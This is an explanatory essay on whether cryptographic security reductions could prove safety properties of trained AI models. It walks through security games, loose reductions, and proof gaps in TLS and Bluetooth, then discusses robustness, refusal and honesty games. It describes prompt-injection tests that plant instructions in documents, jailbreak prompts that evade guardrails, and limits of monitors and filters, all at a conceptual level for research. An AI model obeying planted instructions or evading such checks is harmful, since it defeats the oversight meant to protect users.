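# Can the safety of a learned model be proved by reduction, as in cryptography?

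## What does a security proof in cryptography prove?

Provable security is the branch of cryptography that uses mathematical theorems to support claims about encryption, digital signatures and similar schemes. The theorems are conditional. A typical one states that anyone who could break the scheme with a feasible amount of computing could also solve a mathematical problem that specialists believe is infeasible to solve, such as factoring very large numbers. A proof of this kind is called a reduction. Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali introduced the approach in the early 1980s, and most modern cryptographic proofs follow it. Some researchers would like theorems of the same form for trained models (neural networks that get their weights by fitting data), because a test excludes only the attacks that somebody tried, while a reduction covers every efficient attack within its stated terms.

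### The parts of a proof

A security proof starts from a security game, a precisely defined experiment between an adversary and a challenger who runs the scheme honestly, with a rule that fixes when the adversary wins. In the usual game for encryption, the adversary names two messages of equal length. The challenger draws a secret key, tosses a coin to choose one of the messages, encrypts it and hands over the ciphertext. The adversary wins by guessing which message was encrypted. Blind guessing wins half the time, so cryptographers measure how far the adversary's chance of winning exceeds one half, and they call this excess its advantage. The game favors the adversary, who picks the messages and has to recover only a single bit.

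The designer then limits how long the adversary may run, what it may see, and how many questions it may ask the challenger. Within those limits, the adversary can be any algorithm. The limit on running time matters because an adversary with unlimited time can usually try every key.

The proof also needs an assumption, an unproved statement that no efficient algorithm solves a certain problem. The reduction connects this assumption to the game by turning any successful adversary into a solver for the problem. Bellare (1999), in *Practice-Oriented Provable-Security*, describes the reduction as a "wrapper", extra code put around a program that breaks the scheme to make a program that breaks the underlying problem. In the ideal case, which Barthe (2026), in *Formalization of Security*, calls tight, the solver succeeds almost as often as the adversary and runs only slightly longer.

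If the assumption is true, the solver cannot exist, so no adversary within the limits wins the game noticeably more often than a guesser. Many published proofs also replace a real component with an ideal one, most often a hash function with a perfectly random function (a random oracle). A proof that relies only on hardness assumptions is said to be in the standard model.

There are two ways to define "efficient" and "noticeably" exactly. Asymptotic security defines both in terms of a security parameter λ, a number such as the key length that the designer can raise to make attacks harder. An algorithm is efficient if some polynomial in λ, such as λ² or λ⁵, bounds its number of steps. An advantage is negligible if it eventually drops below 1/λᶜ for every fixed c, so 2^(−λ) is negligible but 1/λ¹⁰ is not. An adversary who repeats an attack with a negligible chance of success a polynomial number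 of times still has only a negligible chance, because a polynomial times a negligible function is negligible. But an asymptotic theorem holds only for "large enough" λ, so it doesn't help someone choose between a 128-bit and a 256-bit key.

In concrete security, a proof gives a numerical bound on an attacker's chance of success. Bellare's example is the CBC MAC, a way of using a block cipher to attach a tag to a message so that the receiver can detect forgeries. An attacker who has seen q correctly tagged messages, each at most n blocks long, can forge a new tag with probability at most δ + (3q²n² + 1)/2ˡ, where l is the cipher's block length in bits and δ is the chance of telling the cipher apart from a random function. With 64-bit blocks and about a million messages (2²⁰) of 16 blocks each, the second term is roughly 1 in 22,000. At sixteen million messages it is about 1 in 85, so the user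 should change the key well before then. Known attacks succeed after about 2^(l/2) messages, so the bound is close to the real risk. *A Concrete Security Treatment of Symmetric Encryption* (Bellare, Desai and colleagues, 2000) gives similar bounds for two of the most popular ways of encrypting with a block cipher, again with attacks that match them.

### A worked example: the stream cipher

The oldest unbreakable cipher is the one-time pad. Sender and receiver share a uniformly random string r as long as the message m, and the sender transmits r ⊕ m, where ⊕ means adding bit by bit and dropping the carry (1 ⊕ 1 = 0). For a given message, each possible ciphertext comes from exactly one r, so the ciphertext is uniformly random too, whatever the message. Even an eavesdropper with unlimited computing power learns nothing about the message beyond its length. The drawback is that the parties need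 a key as long as everything they will ever send.

A stream cipher replaces r with the output of a pseudorandom generator, a public deterministic function G that stretches a short random seed k of λ bits, which serves as the key, into n bits. No efficient algorithm can distinguish these n bits from truly random ones. The sender encrypts m by computing c = G(k) ⊕ m, and the receiver recovers m by computing c ⊕ G(k).

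The output of G cannot be truly random. University of Ottawa's *Cryptography Lecture 3* (2026) shows why with a toy generator that turns 3 bits into 4. The generator has at most 8 different outputs, but there are 16 strings of 4 bits. An algorithm that lists all the outputs and accepts exactly the strings on the list will always accept the generator's output, and will accept a random string at most half the time. The difference between the two acceptance rates, here at least 1/2, is the algorithm's advantage as a distinguisher. With a 1,024-bit seed, the list would have up to 2¹⁰²⁴ entries, too many for anyone to search. The stream cipher can therefore be secure only against adversaries with limited computing power.

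Kalai (2025), in *Lecture 3*, a set of notes for a cryptography course at MIT, uses this scheme for the first reduction of the course. Suppose an efficient adversary A wins the encryption game for two messages m₀ and m₁ with probability at least 1/2 + ε. Build a distinguisher D out of it. D receives an n-bit string r without knowing where r comes from, and does this:

1. Toss a fair coin to get a bit b.
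2. Compute r ⊕ m_b and give it to A as the ciphertext.
3. If A guesses b correctly, output 1, for "pseudorandom". Otherwise output 0, for "random".

If r came from the generator, then r = G(k) for a random key k, and A receives exactly what the challenger would send in the real game. A guesses correctly with probability at least 1/2 + ε, so D outputs 1 with at least that probability.

If r is truly random, A receives a one-time-pad ciphertext. This string is uniformly random whichever message was encrypted, so it carries no information about b. A therefore guesses b correctly with probability exactly 1/2, whatever its strategy, and D outputs 1 with probability 1/2.

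The difference between the two rates is D's advantage in telling the generator from true randomness, and it is at least ε. D runs A once, tosses a coin and does n bit additions, so it is efficient whenever A is. If G is pseudorandom, ε must therefore be negligible. The reduction is also tight, so a bound of 2⁻⁴⁰ on the advantage of distinguishers gives the same bound for adversaries that run in slightly less time.

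The argument does not depend on how A works, so the theorem applies whether A is a statistical test or a method that nobody has invented yet. Testing any number of attacks could not establish a result this general.

The proof still assumes that G is pseudorandom. Kalai's notes state that pseudorandom generators exist if one-way functions do, meaning functions that are easy to compute and hard to invert. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. If P equals NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve, then there are no pseudorandom generators. The theorem about the stream cipher would still be true, but it would not show that any cipher is secure.

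### What a loose reduction costs

Suppose the designer assumes only that no efficient algorithm, given the first bits of G's output, can predict the next bit much better than by guessing. Kalai proves that this seemingly weaker property implies pseudorandomness, and the proof shows how a reduction loses strength.

Let H₀, H₁, …, Hₙ be n-bit strings, where the first i bits of Hᵢ come from the generator and the rest are coin tosses. H₀ is then purely random and Hₙ is pure generator output. If a distinguisher tells H₀ from Hₙ with advantage ε, its advantages on the n neighbouring pairs must add up to at least ε, so on at least one pair its advantage is ε/n or more. The strings in that pair differ only in whether one particular bit comes from the generator or a coin toss, so the distinguisher can be used to predict that bit. The predictor gives the distinguisher the known bits, a guess for the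 next bit and coin tosses for the rest, then keeps or flips the guess according to the distinguisher's answer. A distinguisher with advantage ε thus becomes a predictor with advantage ε/n.

For a user, the theorem turns a cap on the advantage of predictors into a cap on the advantage of distinguishers that is n times weaker. Suppose the output has n = 2³⁰ bits, about 134 megabytes, and every predictor's advantage is assumed to be at most 2⁻⁴⁰, less than one in a trillion. The guarantee for the stream cipher is then 2³⁰ × 2⁻⁴⁰ = 2⁻¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, which does not rule out an eavesdropper who picks the right message 50.1 per cent of the time. To bring the guarantee back to 2⁻⁴⁰, the designer must assume a cap of 2⁻⁷⁰ on predictors, which will usually mean a longer seed and a slower generator. An asymptotic theorem does not show this loss, because n is a polynomial in λ and a negligible advantage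 multiplied by a polynomial is still negligible.

Reductions can also lose running time. Damgård's *A “proof-reading” of some issues in cryptography* describes this loss with a function f, where anyone who breaks the scheme in time T can solve the hard problem in time f(T). If f(T) is T² and the problem takes 2⁸⁰ steps, the theorem shows only that an attack takes at least 2⁴⁰ steps, which an ordinary computer can perform. A loose reduction does not show that such an attack exists, and Damgård points out that a tight reduction may exist but not yet have been found.

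Sometimes the loss in a reduction is so large that the proof guarantees nothing. Koblitz and Menezes (2019) give two examples in *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*, an overview of fifteen years of their own criticism. The first is the Blum-Blum-Shub generator, whose security rests on the hardness of factoring. People had taken an asymptotic result to justify extracting 9 bits from each step with a 768-bit modulus. When Koblitz and Menezes put those figures into the best concrete theorems, one theorem guaranteed security only against adversaries whose running time is less than a huge negative number. The second is QUAD, a stream cipher with a loose proof. Attackers broke the cipher at one of its three parameter settings and the underlying problem assumed to be hard at another. At the third setting, the proof guaranteed nothing.

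### What the theorem leaves out

In the stream cipher's game, the adversary sees only one ciphertext. If the sender encrypts two messages m and m′ with the same key, an eavesdropper can XOR the ciphertexts to cancel G(k) and obtain m ⊕ m′. Anyone who knows one message can then recover the other. The game also doesn't let the adversary alter ciphertexts. Flipping a bit of the ciphertext flips the same bit of the message, so someone who knows where the amount appears in a payment order can change it without the key. Neither attack contradicts the theorem, because the game allows neither. Cryptographers respond by defining stronger games, in which the adversary may request many encryptions or submit altered ciphertexts, and designing schemes that are secure in them.

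Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), expects such gaps in almost every practical system with a claimed security proof. In an online discussion about cryptography as a model for alignment, he guessed that a layperson with a theoretical background could quickly describe attacks outside the proof. He based this on experience and gave no count. He did not think such gaps discredit the proofs, which in his view exclude large classes of attack, and no serious reader expects more of them. He thought the known gaps stay open mostly because people do not care enough about security to close them.

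The security proofs for TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic, were mathematically sound, but attackers used details that the proofs' models did not contain. According to Koblitz and Menezes, Hugo Krawczyk proved in 2001 that the protocol's way of combining encryption with authentication was secure, in a model that left out the padding that fills the last block. Two years later, Canvel and three co-authors recovered plaintext by watching how a server reacted to bad padding. A new version of TLS made the reactions more alike. In 2011, Paterson, Ristenpart and Shrimpton proved that version secure on condition that a failed decryption does not reveal its cause, and warned that the proof might not apply otherwise. In 2013, AlFardan and Paterson measured the tiny timing differences that remained and used them in a successful attack.

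The mismatch between proof and protocol was cruder in Bluetooth. In 2009, Yehuda Lindell proved the security of the step in which two devices agree on a key and their owner compares a six-digit number on both screens. In the proof, the number depends on both coordinates of the elliptic-curve points that the devices exchange, but in the actual protocol it depends only on the x-coordinates. In 2018, Biham and Neumann replaced the y-coordinates in transit, which left the six-digit numbers unchanged, and in one run out of four both devices ended up with a key the attacker knew. The attack worked on every Bluetooth implementation.

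The assumption behind a reduction can also turn out to be false. The reduction is then still valid, but it no longer gives any assurance that the scheme is secure. In 2013 a new construction called a multilinear map led to many ambitious schemes, and researchers proposed four variants of a hardness assumption to support them, all of which proved false. For another encryption scheme, whose designers claimed that breaking it would take at least 2⁸⁰ operations, attackers found the private key in 5 minutes at one setting and in 30 at another.

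A security proof can also contain errors, or be correct but misinterpreted. Koblitz and Menezes list flawed proofs for several dozen kinds of protocol. One of their best-known objections concerns a 2006 proof by Bellare for NMAC, a message authentication code. Bellare concluded that NMAC with the hash function SHA-1 was secure up to about 2⁶⁰ queries. But the reduction relied on a pair of messages that exists mathematically and that nobody can find in practice. The assumption therefore had to hold against attacks with similar help, and on that reading the proof guaranteed security only up to 2³⁰ queries at best. Barthe surveys software that checks such proofs, which can detect errors in the reasoning but not omissions in the security model. In 2019 Drucker and Gueron found an attack on one mode of TLS 1.3 that several teams had already analysed, some by hand and some with automated tools.

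### How much the gaps matter

The dispute over security proofs began with Koblitz and Menezes (2004). *Another Look at "Provable Security"* argued that the theorem-proof style of mathematics is of limited relevance to cryptography and often produces confusing and misleading papers. The two sides hardly differ about what the theorems state. Bellare had already written that the name "provable security" is misleading and that he sometimes preferred "reductionist security". Damgård prefers "security reduction", and Koblitz and Menezes would drop the term altogether. Koblitz and Menezes also grant that proofs force designers to be precise and rule out some categories of attack. They complain that users put too much trust in the word "proved", that researchers stop looking for flaws, and that designers complicate a protocol to make the proof work, which can introduce new vulnerabilities. For confidence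 in a system, they rely on old-fashioned attempts to break it and on sound engineering.

Goldreich (2006), in *On Post-Modern Cryptography*, replied that rigorous analysis is indispensable. He argued that systems are nearly always harmed by behaviour their designers did not expect, so intuition and experience are weakest where cryptography needs them. He saw errors in proofs as a reason to do the analysis more carefully.

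Damgård's reply is more specific, and more useful on the value of loose reductions. He discusses Daniel Bleichenbacher's attack on an older standard for encryption with RSA, the public-key system related to factoring. The attack exploited a fault in how the standard handled messages and made no progress on inverting the RSA function itself. Damgård argues that no such shortcut could have existed if the standard had come with a polynomial reduction to the RSA problem, however loose. The arithmetic supports him for attacks that take few steps. If a reduction multiplies the work by 2³⁰, it turns an attack of 2²⁰ steps into a method of inverting RSA in 2⁵⁰ steps, far fewer than the 2⁸⁰ or so that he takes the best known algorithms to need. An attack of 2⁶⁰ steps gives a method that takes 2⁹⁰, which is slower than those algorithms, so the reduction does not rule it out. A loose reduction can therefore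 exclude blunders in the design, but it gives little help in choosing a key length, and Koblitz and Menezes are right that people have used loose reductions for that anyway.

The later history of that standard partly supports each side. RSA Corporation adopted a replacement, OAEP, for which Bellare and Phillip Rogaway had published a proof that uses a random oracle. Bleichenbacher's attacks do not work on OAEP, although Bellare notes that its designers had not thought of them. The design with a proof therefore withstood the kind of unforeseen attack that Goldreich's argument describes. Victor Shoup later found a gap in the original proof, which others repaired for RSA. In 2001 James Manger broke a version of OAEP by observing how and when it rejected malformed ciphertexts, and no game of that period let the adversary measure response times.

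Goldreich argues that a proof based on an unproved assumption is still more useful than simply assuming the scheme is secure, because people can judge a simple, clear assumption more easily than a complicated one. Koblitz and Menezes object that in some papers the assumption is "a thinly disguised version of the adversary's task", so the reduction does not provide a simpler assumption. The reduction for the stream cipher does provide one. Its assumption concerns one public function, which anyone can examine for biased bits and hidden correlations without knowing who will send what to whom.

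## Can a safety property of a trained model be written as a security game?

The stream-cipher proof depends on an undisputed rule for winning the encryption game. The adversary wins if the bit it guesses matches the challenger's coin toss. A proof about a trained model needs an equally definite rule for what counts as breaking the model. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) proposes a single game meant to cover classifiers, chatbots and agents (systems that output code for an environment to run).

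### A general game

The game treats an AI system as two algorithms. LEARN takes training data and produces a model, often over several rounds, such as pre-training followed by fine-tuning. INFER takes the model, a user's prompt and a context (system instructions, retrieved documents, tool outputs) and returns a result. A predicate φ takes the prompt, context and result, and returns true if the result is acceptable and false otherwise. By acceptable, Villa and colleagues mean correct, useful and harmless.

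A set of flags determines what the adversary may do. One gives it white-box access to the trained model, another gives it black-box access, and two more let it tamper with the training data in chosen rounds or with the context at inference. The challenger trains the model, the adversary uses its powers and picks a prompt, and the challenger runs INFER. The adversary wins if φ is false. A side condition excludes trivial wins, such as when an adversary who may rewrite all the training data teaches the model that elephants fly and then asks whether they do.

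Every model sometimes fails without an adversary, so the advantage subtracts this ordinary failure rate from the adversary's winning rate. If the model gives acceptable results with probability p when nobody interferes, its ordinary failure rate is 1 − p. For example, if a model is normally right 99 per cent of the time and an attacker can make it fail 60 per cent of the time, the advantage is 0.60 − 0.01 = 0.59. Villa and colleagues call a system secure up to ε if no efficient adversary with the given powers has an advantage above ε, and they use this definition in a theorem about combining a model with a filter.

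The baseline is harder to set than the example suggests, because the success rate p has to hold for every efficient algorithm that picks a prompt without seeing the trained model, not just for typical prompts. One such algorithm multiplies two large primes and asks for the factors. If φ counts a missing answer as a failure, p is then close to zero and the baseline is close to one, so no adversary can have much of an advantage, however badly the model behaves. Another algorithm could train its own model on similar data and search for prompts that break it, so the baseline also includes attacks that transfer between models. A usable version of the game would measure p on a stated distribution of ordinary prompts.

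### The robustness game

*Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) uses such a distribution in a narrower game, in which a classifier should give the same label after small changes to the input.

1. The challenger draws labelled examples from a distribution D and trains a classifier h on them.
2. It draws one more example, an input x with label y, and gives both to the adversary.
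3. The adversary, who can query h and draw further examples from D, returns an input x′.

The adversary wins if x′ differs from x in at most b positions and h gives x′ a label other than y. Garg and colleagues also let the classifier output a special symbol to flag suspected tampering. The adversary loses if h outputs this symbol on an altered input. On the original x, the symbol counts as an error, because otherwise a classifier could win by rejecting every input.

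An adversary who returns x unchanged wins at the classifier's ordinary error rate, which is the baseline. A training procedure is computationally robust with risk R if no efficient adversary wins with probability more than R plus a negligible amount. If the adversary's computing power is unlimited, the same game defines an information-theoretic guarantee.

Under the original winning rule, a classifier can lose by being right. A change within the bound might turn a handwritten 1 into a 7, and a classifier that correctly reads the new digit as 7 would lose because its answer differs from the original label y. Garg and colleagues discuss two alternatives. One requires the adversary to make h disagree with the true label of x′, and the other also requires the true label to stay unchanged. All three rules give the same result for photographs and speech, where a small change does not alter what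 people see or hear. But the challenger can apply the original rule just by comparing h's answer with y, which it already has. To find the true label of x′, it would need a procedure that labels arbitrary altered inputs correctly, and people train classifiers because they cannot write such a procedure.

### Can the challenger tell who won?

Robustness can be written as a security game for stable labels under the original rule. If training and sampling are efficient, the whole challenger is efficient, and robustness becomes what the cryptographer Moni Naor calls a falsifiable claim. Anyone who says they can break robustness can prove it by winning the game more often than the claim allows.

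Secrecy of training data is just as easy to judge. The adversary proposes two records, the challenger tosses a coin to decide which one to train on, and the adversary tries to work out from the model which record was used. The challenger knows the result of the toss, so it can check the adversary's guess. However, Villa and colleagues prove that strict secrecy for every record reduces the model's accuracy.

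Judging whether a model refuses harmful requests is harder, and how hard depends on how the rule is written. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) proves that, if a model can output any string, a program can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one exactly when some algorithm can decide which outputs are forbidden. The challenger needs the same algorithm. For a list of banned phrases, one pass over the text is enough.

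There may be no such algorithm for a rule about what an output does. One example is the rule that the model must not write programs that ever perform a certain harmful action. From any program M, one can build another that runs M silently and performs the action once M finishes. An algorithm that recognised all harmful programs could therefore determine whether any given M ever finishes, which Alan Turing proved no algorithm can do. Amer and colleagues extend the argument to messages that would lead a recipient to do harm, provided the recipient carries out instructions exactly and has unlimited time and memory. People do not meet these conditions, and Amer and colleagues state explicitly that this is not a theorem about persuasion.

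Much of the harm that people worry about lies in the consequences of a model's output. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, give the example of a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients. Villa and colleagues declare φ "not implementable". Even usefulness is hard to test. An assistant who says that your next meeting is the one after your current meeting is correct but unhelpful. People also disagree about what φ should be. Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, starts from the premise that no universal definition of good and bad output exists, and uses the policy of whoever hosts the system instead.

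Some rules about agents avoid the difficulty because checking them doesn't require a judgment about harm. In *AgentSecBench* (2026), a set of security tests for agents, the challenger draws a random string of λ bits, and the adversary plants an instruction in a document asking the model to produce that string. The challenger can then search the output for the string, which shows that the model followed an instruction from an unauthorized source. Rules that name specific actions can also be checked this way. Amer and colleagues show that a monitor can enforce such a rule exactly if it sees every action in advance and can stop it, so a challenger with a complete log could judge whether an agent ever paid an account that was not on an approved list.

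Honesty is the hardest of the four to write as a game. A challenger can ask questions it knows the answers to and count the false replies, but this measures accuracy, and a model that gets a sum wrong by mistake has not lied. A lie has to conflict with what the model in some sense believes, and there is no agreed way to determine a model's beliefs from its weights. There is no general test for truth either. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, no algorithm can list all the true statements of arithmetic and no false ones, although truth is decidable for statements that involve only addition. Amer and colleagues warn against concluding from such results that deception is undecidable, since somebody must first specify the property and the class of computations. One checkable substitute would be to ask the same question with and without a reason to mislead in the prompt, and let the adversary win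 if the model answers correctly only when the reason is absent. This test would miss a model that always lies.

### What goes wrong without a test

A game with an uncomputable φ is still well defined, because once the set of harmful outputs is defined, each adversary has a definite probability of winning, even if nobody can calculate it. But nobody can then prove a break just by playing the game. An uncomputable φ also rules out reductions like the one in the stream-cipher proof, where the distinguisher outputs 1 when the adversary guesses correctly and so has to check the adversary's answer. For harmful outputs, such a reduction would have to evaluate φ, which no program can do.

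Real models have a maximum output length. There are finitely many outputs of up to n characters, so an exact test for them exists, if only as an enormous table of correct verdicts. But Amer and colleagues prove that, for an undecidable rule, no algorithm can take n and produce such a test.

A test φ can also be too easy to compute for a reduction to be useful, because the developer could run it on every output and withhold whatever failed, without relying on any hard problem. Ball and colleagues model harm as an oracle that neither the model nor the filter can consult, because a filter would be trivial to build if harm were easy to recognise. If φ is uncomputable, though, a reduction is very hard to construct.

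The properties that avoid this problem are those where the challenger knows something the deployed system does not, such as the original label, the coin or the planted string. In cryptographic games the challenger usually has such knowledge, because it draws the secret key. For harm, the challenger would need to know an action's consequences, and Ball and colleagues point out that in some situations the only way to judge an action is to carry it out.

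In practice, evaluators replace φ with something they can compute. According to Villa and colleagues, they often decide whether an attack got past a model's safeguards by searching the output for a keyword. Others use a second model to judge the output. Either substitute gives a game that can be run, but a theorem about that game would cover only what the substitute detects, and any harmful output it missed would count as safe.

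### There is no key length to raise

Asymptotic security needs a security parameter, such as a cipher's key length. The definition by Villa and colleagues limits the adversary to polynomial time but has no parameter for the polynomial to depend on. For one fixed model, any attack that finishes takes some fixed number of steps, so the polynomial-time limit doesn't exclude any such attack.

Garg and colleagues use the input length, n, as the security parameter. Longer inputs do not by themselves make a classifier harder to attack, and some results they cite suggest the opposite. For several standard high-dimensional distributions, such as the Gaussian, small changes can turn almost any input into one the classifier gets wrong. If the input's coordinates are independent and distance is the number of coordinates changed, an efficient algorithm can find such changes. In Garg and colleagues' own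 example, n also sets the length of a cryptographic key, and the key makes the classifier hard to attack.

The λ in *AgentSecBench* is likewise a property of the planted string. The chance that a random 128-bit string appears by accident is 2⁻¹²⁸. But a model that copies 64 random bits when an attacker tells it to will probably copy 128. Developers can add weights or training data, but there is no known law for how much longer an attack would then take.

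That leaves a concrete statement, like the one for the CBC MAC, that no adversary running for at most t steps and making at most q queries has an advantage above ε. This is a respectable form of theorem, but when attacks improve a thousandfold, the developer cannot restore the margin by raising a security parameter and has to train a new model and prove a new bound.

### An attack written into the adversary

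In a concrete security statement about one released model, where the adversary may choose any prompt, computational robustness amounts to the claim that no bad prompt exists. If at least one prompt leads to an unacceptable result, a program that only prints that prompt is short and fast, and it wins every time if INFER is deterministic. Perhaps nobody knows which program it is, but the claim that no efficient adversary wins covers all efficient programs, known or unknown, so it is false.

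The robustness game is less exposed, because the challenger draws x at random and the adversary needs an alteration that works for that x. This gives little protection if x comes from a public test set, because the adversary could contain an altered copy of every image. For 10,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, the copies would take up about 31 megabytes.

NIST, the US standards institute, announced in June 2026 that one of its scientists, Vassilev, had proved that some prompt can always get an AI system to disregard its rules. The proof supports a weaker claim, that it is impossible to prove that every program which outputs a certain prompt is longer than n bits. A checker can fail to prove this about a prompt and still recognise the prompt as forbidden, and a filter that blocks everything is never evaded. Even if the announced claim were true, it would not rule out computational robustness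 in any useful sense, because, as NIST notes, the proof gives no method for finding the prompt.

Cryptographers face the same problem with hash functions. A hash function maps strings of any length to n bits. There are 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1 strings of at most n bits and only 2ⁿ outputs, so two of the strings must share an output, which is called a collision, and some short program prints them. According to the blog post *A footnote on collision-resistance*, people who still call certain hash functions collision resistant mean that "no human being knows the algorithm".

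The traditional remedy is to define a family of hash functions and have the challenger select one with a random public key. A program with one collision written into it is then useless against most keys. Rogaway (2006), in *Formalizing Human Ignorance*, objects that this does not describe the hash functions people use. SHA-1 is a single function, and NIST, which published it, never indicated that it was drawn from a family. Another remedy is to treat the output length as a security parameter and require a single program to find collisions at every length. This works for hash functions because no program can contain infinitely many collisions, but a network has no such parameter.

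Rogaway's own solution is to keep the hash function and reword the theorem. The usual wording is that if an efficient attack on a protocol exists, then an efficient collision finder exists. This is trivially true, because the collision finder exists whether or not the protocol can be attacked. Rogaway instead states the reduction as an explicit procedure that turns any attack on the protocol into a collision finder, so someone who knows how to break the protocol also knows how to find a collision.

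His main example is a signature scheme that hashes a long message X and signs only H(X). Suppose an attacker A obtains signatures on messages of its choice and forges one on a new message X*. The reduction generates its own signing keys, runs A, answers A's requests by hashing and signing, and keeps a list of the hashes. When A outputs its forgery, the reduction looks for H(X*) on the list. If H(X*) equals the hash of an earlier message Xᵢ, then Xᵢ and X* are a collision, and the reduction prints them. If H(X*) is not on the list, A has produced a valid signature on a hash value that was never signed. A second procedure, which forwards A's requests to the real signer, uses this signature to break the underlying signature scheme. Every forgery is one of these two cases, so A's success rate is at most the sum of the two procedures' success rates.

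The argument does not depend on there being no collision finder. Its stronger form requires only the ability to run the attacker A, not access to A's code, so Rogaway can allow A to be a person who is good at the task. This would suit language models, since people write many of the attacks on them by hand.

For a network, the corresponding theorem would give an explicit procedure for turning any method of finding a bad input for these particular weights into a solution to some problem P, such as factoring a published number that nobody has managed to factor. Such a theorem would be meaningful for a single fixed network, without a security parameter. But a bad input would have to yield the solution to P, so the weights would need some built-in connection with P, which fitting data does not normally create.

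Rogaway's form of theorem also requires that nobody know a bad input. That is a fair assumption for a hash function that has survived years of attack, but it usually fails for language models. Vassilev cites tests from 2025 in which prompt-based attacks on agents succeeded nearly every time. If a valid reduction existed for one of those models, anyone with a working attack could use the reduction to solve P, so this form of theorem is available only for models that people cannot already break.

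### Drawing a fresh model

Villa and colleagues and Garg and colleagues both use the same approach as keyed hash functions, though they don't present it as an answer to this problem. In their games, the challenger trains the model after the adversary's program is fixed, and the winning rate is an average over the training data and the random choices made during training. Each model may have its own bad inputs, but the adversary's program cannot contain the bad inputs for every model.

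The theorem would then be about the training procedure, and it would cover the released model only as a typical product of that procedure. If a developer trains k models and releases the one with the best test scores, that model may not be typical. An adversary's winning rate against it can be up to k times the rate in the game, because the developer may happen to choose a model that the adversary can beat.

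The randomness also has to change which inputs are bad. A hash key is designed to change which inputs collide, but nobody chooses random starting weights for a similar purpose. Villa and colleagues note that attackers can optimise a prompt against one model and transfer it to others with a similar architecture, including models they cannot inspect. If one prompt breaks 30 per cent of the models that a training procedure produces, a program that outputs that prompt wins the game 30 per cent of the time, so retraining gives little protection.

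The game also takes a lot of computation, because every round requires a new training run. Telling a winning rate of 2 per cent from one of 1 per cent takes on the order of a thousand rounds, which is feasible for a small image classifier but not for a large language model. If a reduction trains the model as the challenger does, its running time includes that training. A realistic figure for training a large language model is 10²⁵ operations, or about 2⁸³ steps before the adversary starts. A problem that takes 2⁸⁰ steps to solve would be useless here, because solving it directly would take fewer steps than running the reduction.

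## What can serve as the hard problem?

A reduction for a trained model must show that anyone who breaks the model can also solve some problem P that people believe is hard. It is easy to choose a P that makes the reduction valid but useless. If P is "find a bad input for this model", anyone who breaks the model has already solved P, and the theorem gives no reason to think that either task is hard.

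### What makes an assumption worth having

In 2003, Naor's *On Cryptographic Assumptions and Challenges* illustrated this trap with a story. Alice has invented a signature scheme, and Bob asks which assumption its security depends on. She names a new function, a new hash function, and the assumption that nobody who has seen many signatures can produce a new one. Bob has to work out whether this is any weaker than assuming the scheme is secure.

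Naor's remedy is to grade assumptions by how people could discover that they are false. For assumptions in the top grade, someone can publish a short challenge that anyone able to break the assumption can solve, and everyone can check the solution quickly. The assumption that factoring is hard is in this grade, because anyone can check an answer by multiplying the two primes. But if only one number in a million were easy to factor, the assumption could be false while a randomly chosen challenge stayed unsolved, so Naor lets the solver pick from a large set of numbers.

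For a pseudorandom generator, like the one in the stream cipher, Naor offers only a larger challenge, made up of many pairs of strings. One string in each pair is random and the other is an output of the generator, and the solver has to identify the random one clearly more than half the time. The smaller the solver's advantage over guessing, the more pairs are needed to detect it. In the lowest grade, the adversary may ask questions during the attack, so there is no challenge to publish in advance and a referee has to run the attacker's program. Some assumptions have no grade, such as the assumption that anyone who outputs a certain pair of numbers must know the exponent linking them, since a referee cannot easily tell whether an attacker knows it.

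The robustness game with queries belongs in the lowest grade of falsifiability. Naor finds a security proof interesting when it derives a claim that is hard to falsify from an assumption that is easy to falsify. By that standard, a proof that a classifier is robust if factoring is hard would be a real gain.

Even the lowest grade is useful in practice. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) gave five AI models 191 tasks, each a cryptographic design to attack. The model submits an attack program, and the benchmark runs it against a fresh copy of the security game, with no human judge. The five models broke between 65 and 86 per cent of the 49 designs for which practical attacks were already known. They also found new attacks, one of which exposed an error in the published security proof of the encryption scheme KINDI.

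Attacks that are too slow to run are harder to check. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported an attack on HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and a faster attack on a shortened version of the cipher AES. The blog post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) contrasts the two. The HAWK attack runs in a few hours against a weakened version of the scheme, so anyone can check it by running the code. The AES attack is too slow to run, so somebody has to check a proof, and even a machine-checked proof supports the result only if its theorem is stated correctly.

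An assumption should also make sense without the scheme it supports, so that people with no interest in the scheme have a reason to attack it. Such people have studied lattice problems, which concern regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. *Beyond LWE* (2026) maps the assumptions in the field and the proposed quantum attacks on them, including an algorithm that Chen proposed in 2024 and later withdrew.

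### Where the assumption could come from

Factoring and the main lattice problems meet these conditions. Their drawback is that somebody would have to build the connection with a network's weights.

Hypotheses from complexity theory, such as P ≠ NP, are older and broader, but they usually concern the worst case. They imply that every fast algorithm fails on some inputs, without showing how to find those inputs. A cryptographer has to generate hard instances on demand, usually together with a secret solution. Likewise, a theorem that finding adversarial examples is hard for some networks would not show that it is hard for the network a developer has trained.

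Problems that no algorithm can solve have the same weakness. Zhang (2026), in *What AI Cannot Solve*, asks whether they could support a cryptography that withstands AI. No algorithm can decide for every polynomial equation whether it has a whole-number solution, but this does not make any particular equation hard. Zhang's sample encryption scheme relies on an ordinary unproved assumption, that nobody can efficiently invert certain systems of quadratic equations.

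That leaves assumptions about trained models themselves. They connect with the weights automatically, but they risk repeating Alice's mistake.

### A case where the assumption is about trained networks

In *A cryptographic approach to black box adversarial machine learning* (2019), Shi, Hsu and Bishop constructed an image classifier with a reduction of this kind. A server hosts the classifier and either returns only a label or abstains. The attacker knows the training data and the training algorithm, and has an image x that the server labels correctly as class y. To win, the attacker must find a small change to x that makes the server return a wrong label. An abstention does not count as a win.

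The defence keeps secret what the server's networks have learned to distinguish. For each of M networks, the server labels every class +1 or −1 by coin toss, then trains the network to tell the two groups apart. One network might separate cats, ships and frogs from everything else, and another might separate cats, trucks and birds. A class's M labels form its codeword.

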